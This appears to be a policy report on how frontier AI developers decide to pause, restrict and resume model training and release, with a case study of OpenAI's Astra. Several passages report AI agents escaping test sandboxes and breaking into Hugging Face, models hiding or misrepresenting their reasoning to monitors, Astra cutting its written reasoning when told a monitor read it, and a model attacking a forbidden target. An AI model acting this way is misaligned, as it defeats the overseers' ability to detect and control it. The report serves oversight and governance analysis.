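No single executive has all the knowledge needed to assess Heron. A virologist can judge whether its advice would help a novice in a laboratory, and a security engineer can judge whether its sandbox would contain it. Engineers who know how to draw out a model's abilities can tell whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability. Alignment researchers have to consider whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and a statistician can work out how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

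Meta involves engineers, product managers, lawyers and security and policy staff in its assessments. It also expects to need government officials' help with some catastrophic risks, because only they have the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinions, but it doesn't have to. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's requires the people who make the final decision to have particular professional qualifications.

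Experts can help only if the people in charge understand what they have found. Before the Hugging Face breach, some OpenAI staff had recognised the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why it mattered. Decision-makers therefore need at least one adviser who can explain technical findings and whom they will listen to even when those findings are inconvenient.

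The people who decide also have a commercial interest in releasing the model. A release brings revenue, customers and attention soon and with near certainty. A catastrophe may be unlikely, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Executives do have reasons to be careful, including their consciences and the damage a disaster would do to the business. Companies sometimes accept delays for safety. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, though OpenAI itself judged those safeguards good enough.

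Advisers can have a weaker version of the same conflict. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. A member who often recommends delay could worry about losing the position, even if nobody threatens to remove them.

In many large clinical trials, an independent committee examines the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Like the Safety Advisory Group, the committee usually only advises. But its members don't work for the drug's manufacturer, and the manufacturer's staff normally can't see the results by treatment group until the trial ends. An AI developer could copy part of this arrangement by giving a few outsiders seats on its advisory group, with fixed terms that the chief executive can't cut short.

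### How staff can object

Employees may notice problems that never reach the final report, so Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them. All staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Until July 2026, they all received the unredacted report, but Anthropic narrowed the rule because the company was growing and some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely.

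A serious omission is still hard to hide from two hundred readers. They can also compare the full report with the public version and object if the redactions make it misleading. But the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses them, which matters as much as their number. A group made up entirely of people who worked on the model would be less useful than one that included security staff, biologists and researchers from unrelated teams. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. A summary is easier to protect, but its readers are less likely to find an error in the underlying analysis.

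Anthropic's staff can also report possible breaches of the policy, including anonymously. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Every quarter, the board receives a summary of complaints, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticise a company, and Anthropic promises not to use them to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

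Meta is developing a similar procedure with confidential and anonymous reporting. All reports will eventually reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks the officer or the director approved a dangerous model may therefore hesitate to report it.

Meta's procedure covers specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as breaches of its framework, while Anthropic's reporting rule covers only breaches. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had followed every step but still made a reckless decision would have no breach to report. They would have to object through the feedback on the Risk Report or by speaking to colleagues and managers.

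### Employees' doubts in November 2026

Disagreement of this kind became public on 24 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

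The employees disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. As evidence, the spokesperson cited delays in the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

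The article doesn't show how common these views are. Its sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff at two large companies. Worried people also have more reason to contact a reporter than satisfied people. But the technical concerns fit other evidence, including OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Senior staff have voiced similar worries under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

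Neither reply addresses the complaint about executives. A new safety requirement helps only if the people applying it are willing to enforce it, and the employees' doubts were partly about those people. Anthropic's example of delayed training is better evidence, because the company made a real sacrifice.

Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger. The Hugging Face breach came mostly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Internal use also means fewer people can question a decision, since customers and most outside researchers never see the model. If companies start keeping their strongest models internal, a process centred on release will miss some of the most important decisions. Each framework covers some internal use, but usually only after the company decides that the model or its use is risky enough.

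### Deciders inside or outside the company

Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to judge safety arguments. It also wants countries to align their rules, including their standards of evidence, so that developers don't gain by moving to the most lenient country. Without independent bodies, each company sets its own standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published their own policies.

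Companies' technical knowledge gives them a strong argument for making the decision themselves. The staff who trained Heron know which experiments failed, which scores look suspicious and how the safeguards behave under pressure. An outside body would have to learn this from people who want the model approved. It would also need expensive specialists whom the developers are trying to hire.

Speed is another advantage of letting the company decide. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company ran new tests on Astra over a few days, concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical capability, and told the public the next day. A government agency would struggle to react that quickly.

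However, speed is much more valuable for stopping a model than for releasing one. If an agent is breaking into another company's systems, an hour's delay can matter. If Heron is safely stored before release, another week usually costs money and postpones benefits, but it doesn't let an attack continue. Similarly, a company in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear reactor, but the control room operators can shut it down without asking the commission.

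The argument about clear responsibility is more evenly balanced. When one executive decides, everyone knows who is accountable, and OpenAI's leaders can't blame an advisory group that has no veto. If a regulator approves Heron and something goes wrong, the company and the regulator may blame each other. But holding an executive accountable after a catastrophe does little for the victims, and the law can keep a company liable for a product that a regulator has approved.

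Drug approval is an example of a decision made by a strong outside body. A manufacturer pays for the trials and submits the results, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision after its own scientists examine the data. The FDA sometimes consults a committee of outside experts first, but their votes don't bind it. A standard review takes around ten months. That would be very slow for AI, because a developer may have a more capable model ready before the review of the last one ends.

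An outside regulator can become too dependent on the companies it oversees, as has happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, largely because they have the expertise and the agency has limited staff. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress gave the agency more control over those employees. An AI regulator without enough experts of its own could easily become dependent on AI developers in the same way.

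OpenAI is trying an arrangement that lets outside assessors learn more while the company still makes the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on talking to employees, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Assessors who work on site can learn much more than testers who receive a model for three days, but a company can ignore them more easily than it can ignore a regulator.

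The case for letting companies decide for themselves is strongest for stopping a model and for routine releases, where delay would add little safety. It is weakest when a company wants to go ahead with a model that has crossed its highest threshold. Those decisions are rare, the possible harm falls largely on outsiders, and the company has the most to gain from approval. A sensible division would let insiders stop any model at once but require outside approval to release a model at that level or use it internally on a large scale. This would require a government to fund a body with enough technical staff to understand the safety case and enough legal authority to reject it.

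## Criteria for pausing, modifying and resuming

A company can stop Heron at any scale, from ending one running task to withholding the public release. Ending a task takes seconds and ruins one experiment, while withholding a release can cost months of revenue. A company that has prepared only for the largest stops will hesitate to use them, so it needs smaller ones as well.

| What stops | Typical trigger | How easily the company can restart | Main cost |
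|---|---|---|---|
| One running task | A serious alert that staff can't quickly explain | Very easily, by running it again | One experiment and some staff time |
| A class of internal work | A weakness that many tasks share | Gradually, as each kind of work moves to safer systems | Delays for many teams |
| A training run | Bad behaviour during training, or insecure training systems | Fairly easily, from a saved copy of the model | Idle chips and lost time against rivals |
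| Internal deployment | A model that may defeat the controls around it | Easily | Staff lose a tool they rely on |
| Public release | A crossed threshold without adequate safeguards | Easily, if the model is ready | Lost revenue, and lost benefits for users |
| One capability | A danger confined to one subject or tool | Easily, by changing a filter or permission | Blocked work for legitimate users |

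In the summer of 2026, immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately. In mid-August, after a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

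Stopping a whole class of work makes sense when many tasks share a fault. The agents that reached Hugging Face had escaped through a server that other tasks also used, so ending one task would have left the escape route open. But a broad stop also halts the research the company needs to end the pause. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

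Restarting a model is usually easier than repairing the harm from failing to stop it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back answers the model has already given or recover weights that someone has copied. Stopping a task can also do damage, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a customer's database.

### Alternatives to a full stop

A developer can often change Heron, or limit who uses it, without stopping everything. Which remedy works depends on the fault.

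Retraining can change how Heron behaves wherever it runs, including inside the company. In August, OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It trains them to be honest about their actions and limits, and tries to discourage them from exploiting faulty graders. But retraining takes time, and the developer must then check whether Heron has stopped misbehaving or just become better at hiding it.

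Developers can strengthen filters quickly. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model's release. Filtering customers' requests is a good response to misuse in one subject, but it doesn't stop an agent from attacking other systems during training.

Restricted access keeps some of the benefit while reducing the number of people who could misuse the model. It also gives the developer time to learn from a small group of users. Withdrawal applies to a model that is already public, and it is the most disruptive option for customers who have built products on the model. The developer can reduce the disruption by moving them to an older model.

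None of these is enough if the developer can't tell what Heron is doing. A developer that has lost confidence in its monitors has little reason to believe that retraining or a new restriction has worked, which strengthens the case for a pause.

### When a pause is worth its cost

The following rule is an illustration, and no company is known to use it. Suppose a delay would prevent a disaster that otherwise has probability *p*. If the disaster would cause a loss *L* and the delay costs *C*, a pause is worthwhile when

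*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose the delay costs $500 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion. The disaster would cost 200 times as much as the delay, so the company should pause if the probability of disaster is above 1/200, or 0.5%. If an executive is 99% sure that Heron is safe, the remaining 1% is twice that threshold, so the company should pause.

The rule depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, so whoever chooses the estimate largely makes the decision. Suppose half the company's advisers put the probability at 0.1% and the other half at 2%. The average, 1.05%, favours a pause, although half the advisers think the risk is far below the threshold.

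Testing may be better than arguing about the average. Suppose a week of testing costs $25 million and would show which group is right, and each group is equally likely to be right. Releasing Heron immediately has an expected loss of $1.05 billion, and the full pause costs $500 million. If the company tests first, it has an even chance of needing the $500 million pause and an even chance of releasing with an expected loss of $100 million, for an average of $325 million including the test. A short pause to gather evidence is the cheapest choice here, though a real test would rarely show so clearly which group is right.

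The threshold for pausing also depends on whose losses count. If the delay deprives patients, software defenders and other users of benefits worth $2 billion, its full cost is $2.5 billion and the threshold rises to 2.5%. Companies can set the threshold too high if they ignore other people's losses from a disaster. If Heron's developer would bear $5 billion of the $100 billion and counted only its own losses, it would not pause until the probability of disaster passed 10%.

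Finally, a delay may prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents a fraction *f*, the rule becomes

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

If rivals will soon release equally dangerous models, *f* may be only 0.1, which raises the original threshold from 0.5% to 5%. If the company waits a month and fixes nothing, the delay only postpones the harm and *f* is close to zero. A company therefore needs to plan what staff will do during a pause. Pausing may achieve more than expected if rivals do the same, but *f* could be negative if a careful company's pause lets careless rivals take the lead.

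### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 largely because it feared that last possibility. Before then, it had presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

The commitment always had an exception. As GovAI explains, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

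Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change with a collective-action argument. The total risk depends on every developer, and a company that pauses directly reduces only its own share. If the others continue with weak protections, they set the pace of development, and the paused company loses its ability to do safety research and contribute to the public good. The world could then be less safe than if the company had not paused.

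This argument is sound only if the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, and if its pause doesn't persuade governments or other companies to act. Any developer can believe it is the careful one. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons when it announced the change, reporting that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case,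 and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Some of the protections might also be impossible for one company to implement. RAND, a research organisation, says that a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

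### What Anthropic promises now

The policy now ties three commitments to what competitors do. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
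| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither delay applies in a close race that includes one careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous case. The commitments also require strong evidence about companies that keep much of their work secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Even when Anthropic is ahead, the size of its lead limits how long the commitment lasts. If it leads by four months, the commitment may expire after four months, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

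Some people complained that Anthropic had made its old commitment look more binding than it was, and lost trust in its promises. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. The commitment included an exception in a footnote. This weakens the accusation that the company broke an unconditional promise, but many readers reasonably relied on the main text. According to GovAI, some people also argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest.

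GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. It thinks dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would attract much less attention. GovAI also worries that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

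GovAI became more positive after comparing Anthropic's three options. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI prefers the third option, admitting that the promise was unrealistic and publishing more about the risks. It also notes that Anthropic kept its existing protections. But GovAI argues that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should do more to press for regulation.

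The argument that giving up the pledge to pause was honest is strong if Anthropic would never have paused, and GovAI already thought a pause unlikely. However, a pledge can affect a company without leading to a pause. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, including its classifiers against biological and chemical misuse. Giving up the pledge may therefore have removed some of the pressure to finish safeguards on time.

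Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in late February. In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to improve its models' safety even outside the situations listed in the policy. It described the addition as mostly a clarification. The new sentence makes clear that the policy allows a pause, but it sets no trigger and doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November shows that a company can stop without having firmly promised to.

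### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival's similarly dangerous model lacks comparable protection. The overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are stronger.

The clause is stricter than Anthropic's old exception in one way, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has passed a threshold, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was on track to pass one. But a comparison with the rival guarantees very little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Most of the protection then comes from the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

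OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it, while Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it in certain situations. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to hold a company to, because the company must announce any weakening of its safeguards. Anthropic can keep its lower standard simply by concluding that it lacks enough evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's arrangement may not last, since the company is rewriting its framework.

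### A shared limit for all developers

If developers keep going mainly because they fear one another, a common limit could let them all slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a joint slowdown in September 2026, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that this did not settle how to measure the pace. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure.

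Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material it has not seen, and a lower score means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next token probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT‑3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code, or a perplexity of about 2.7.

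In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say they want AI to give people more power over their lives. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it exceeds human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles, that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

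Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind, and report that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". They suggest the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

Perplexity is a practical measure because it is a single number that a developer can obtain before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

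A limit on pretraining loss could become urgent quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, based on scores OpenAI published for 13 of its models. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have taken about four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below its current loss, but at the new rate it would take less than eight months, which leaves little time to agree on rules and build safeguards.

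### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

Loss does not capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT‑4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT‑4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT‑4.5 before the more capable o3.

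Developers could also game the measure by changing how they train a model, so that its loss looks worse although the model is just as capable. For example, a company might leave most computer code out of early training and add it after the measurement, so that the model does badly when tested on predicting code.

Finally, Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly designed limit could therefore slow AI progress while making the resulting models harder to trust.

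*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that a limit would slow development but not stop it. If the estimate held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would bring roughly as much progress as one ordinary year. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer directly, because companies subject to a limit would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

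Kaplan also proposes tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the dangers a limit should prevent, but they are harder to agree on. A model might also hide its ability to evade monitoring.

Perplexity would be more useful as an early warning than as the limit. A rule could require every developer to run the slower tests and publish the results before further training any new model that passed an agreed score. The score would then work like an indicative threshold. A company that kept its loss artificially high would avoid only one of several triggers. Developers would still need a common set of test text, since a score on OpenAI's private code can't be compared directly with a score on another company's data.

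### What a rule for resuming must state

A company under pressure to restart can easily assume that an improved safeguard is good enough. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July, agents were back on the internet within a day. Fixing the known flaws was a poor standard for resuming because it left open whether agents could find others.

A usable rule must specify the required safeguard, the test that shows it works, the people who sign off and the events that would reopen the decision. In an invented example, Heron's developer has paused a class of tests after an agent escaped its sandbox. The company could make each of these parts of its rule more precise.

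| Part of the rule | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Better isolation | No route to the internet, even if an agent takes over a supporting service |
| Test | Successful red-teaming | The company's strongest hacking model and an outside team each try to escape for two weeks, and both fail |
| Signature | Approval by leadership | The head of security and a named executive, neither of whom runs the paused project |
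| Reopening | Continued monitoring | A new route out, an alert that staff can't explain within 30 minutes, or a more capable model |

The people who write the rule should also decide what happens if the test is inconclusive. If work restarts automatically on a set date, staff can wait for that date without fixing anything. A review date is more useful because it stops a pause from continuing through neglect but leaves it in force until someone shows that the safeguard works.

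OpenAI's plans in August had parts of a rule for pausing and resuming work. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and the work could resume once it met them. Staff can check each kind of work against a requirement such as isolation from the internet. For its largest reinforcement learning run, OpenAI first wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, but it didn't publish how much evidence would be enough or which result would keep the run on hold.

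OpenAI's framework is unclear about when development can resume after a model reaches the Critical threshold. One passage orders a halt until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this means development could continue once the safeguards were written down. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The second requirement is much safer, because safeguards can't contain an agent until they are in place.

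The illustrative rule for starting a pause can also help decide how long it should last. If the possible disaster would cost $100 billion, spending $50 million on another week's pause is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. Early weeks may easily meet this threshold as engineers close obvious gaps, while later ones may achieve less. But slow progress justifies restarting only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high and waiting no longer lowers it, the company needs a different safeguard or should abandon the project.

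Restarting in stages limits the harm a mistake can do. A developer can begin with small runs and limited permissions, then expand if monitoring finds nothing serious. OpenAI's smaller training runs follow this approach, but they can't fully show how a model will behave after a much larger run. More training may give it abilities the smaller models lacked. Permission to restart should therefore cover a stated amount of training or level of ability, after which the developer has to test the model again.

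## Two decisions in practice: OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model whose hacking ability worried them, but only OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra in the summer, then released the model in September with its most dangerous functions restricted.

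### Late July: the first pause

By 20 July, OpenAI's staff knew that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the breach. Engineers used the time to isolate research systems better, attack their own defences and extend monitoring. OpenAI's posts about the pause give no start or end date, but it was over by 18 August, when the company described it publicly.

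Two weeks earlier, at the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had already said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI has explained the pause in slightly different ways. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. Both accounts can be true, but outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have stopped without the breach.

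### 6 and 7 August: a suspicion about Astra

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of new tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, though it had not yet given the model that rating. The company announced this the next day and paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, limits on networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and more monitoring.

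OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release, which an official described to Axios as voluntary. The government was still designing its own review of new models. It had briefed some companies that week but had not decided how long a review would take or who would see the models. OpenAI therefore made the decision without a regulator's approval or order.

Work on Astra never stopped completely. By 18 August, some training and testing met the new rules and had continued or resumed, but OpenAI said "a significant number" of other workloads were still paused.

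### 18 to 28 August: the larger training run

OpenAI also held back a much larger reinforcement learning run meant for future versions of Astra. Chief executive Sam Altman gave a reason beyond hacking, telling a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead with the large run. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it said it had done so because new safety and security requirements were in place, and it did not describe any results from the smaller runs. Those results may have been reassuring, but the only public evidence of that is the decision to restart. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point.

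### 1 to 3 September: the rating and the release

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

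The public version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue.

To approve the release, OpenAI's leaders had to judge whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considered three kinds of disaster: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of power plants or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The company assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money needed to cause each one.

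OpenAI also had to consider attacks that Astra might start by itself. Part of its evidence was the hacking test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a forbidden target was nearby. GPT‑5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did.

### What OpenAI's framework required

The framework visibly influenced two of these decisions. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans", and OpenAI gave the Critical threshold as its reason for stopping some Astra work in August. The framework also requires a review of the safeguards before release.

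| Decision | Did the framework require it? | What the public can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause in the summer | Not clearly; the breach prompted it | Exact dates, and how much training stopped |
| Halt to Astra work that missed the new rules | Yes, once a model is Critical; OpenAI acted on a suspicion | How many projects stopped, and for how long |
| Hold on the larger run until 28 August | Not clearly, since it was for later versions | What evidence of alignment OpenAI had when it restarted |
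| Release with restricted hacking functions | It required sufficient safeguards, but not this particular restriction | The full Safeguards Report and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning |

OpenAI acted on its suspicion in August, which is how a precaution should work. By the time it announced the Critical rating, the largest run had restarted and the release was two days away, so the rating itself stopped nothing. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have continued developing Astra under the old security rules for more than three weeks.

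For Astra, OpenAI also chose the safer reading of the framework's order to halt until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. It published a list of new controls on the same day as its warning, so on a literal reading it could have resumed work almost at once. Instead, it kept each project paused until the project met the new rules. Nothing in the framework's wording would force the company to choose this reading again.

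OpenAI has described the Safety Advisory Group's review before release only in outline. It published a summary of the Safeguards Report and withheld details that could help attackers. OpenAI has good reason to keep jailbreaks and security weaknesses secret, but it could also disclose, without helping attackers, whether any member of the group disagreed and whether the group had asked for more tests.

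### Did the pause come too late?

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, criticised OpenAI for pausing late. The history of the breach supports this criticism. OpenAI's staff missed chances to intervene in May and June, and the company stopped training only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and, according to Forlini, four other services.

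The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* raises a similar doubt about whether the company's caution would survive commercial pressure. According to the article, agents had escaped OpenAI's test environments at least three times in three weeks.

OpenAI replied that Astra was not involved and that it had switched off its normal safeguards for the hacking tests. It later tested those safeguards against the breach and concluded that they would have prevented it. This is relevant to customers, who use the model with the safeguards on, but it is a poor answer to the complaint about timing, because a company that switches off its safeguards to measure hacking ability needs some other protection during the test.

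The criticism is much weaker for Astra alone. OpenAI announced its suspicion within a day of forming it and stopped work before it was sure. However, it hasn't published how long earlier versions of Astra had similar abilities, so an earlier warning may have been possible.

Others welcomed the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including the company's head of safety systems. Freedman also warned that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Market pressure was likely to grow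 because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

### Did the release come too soon?

OpenAI released Astra before AISI had finished testing whether an agent could use the model's new abilities to evade a monitor. OpenAI was also still investigating why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. It warned that if monitoring became harder in the same way with later models, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

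In one particularly worrying experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions. Astra wrote much less reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and some successful attacks came with none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor for customers, so the result is a stronger warning about relying on written reasoning than about the system OpenAI released.

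Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". According to Mink of the newsletter The Rundown, Pachocki argued that developers could not go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", because their methods for aligning and monitoring models were too weak. He wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. Pachocki was writing about future models and did not call Astra's release a mistake. Still, someone who shared his doubts could reasonably have wanted AISI to finish first.

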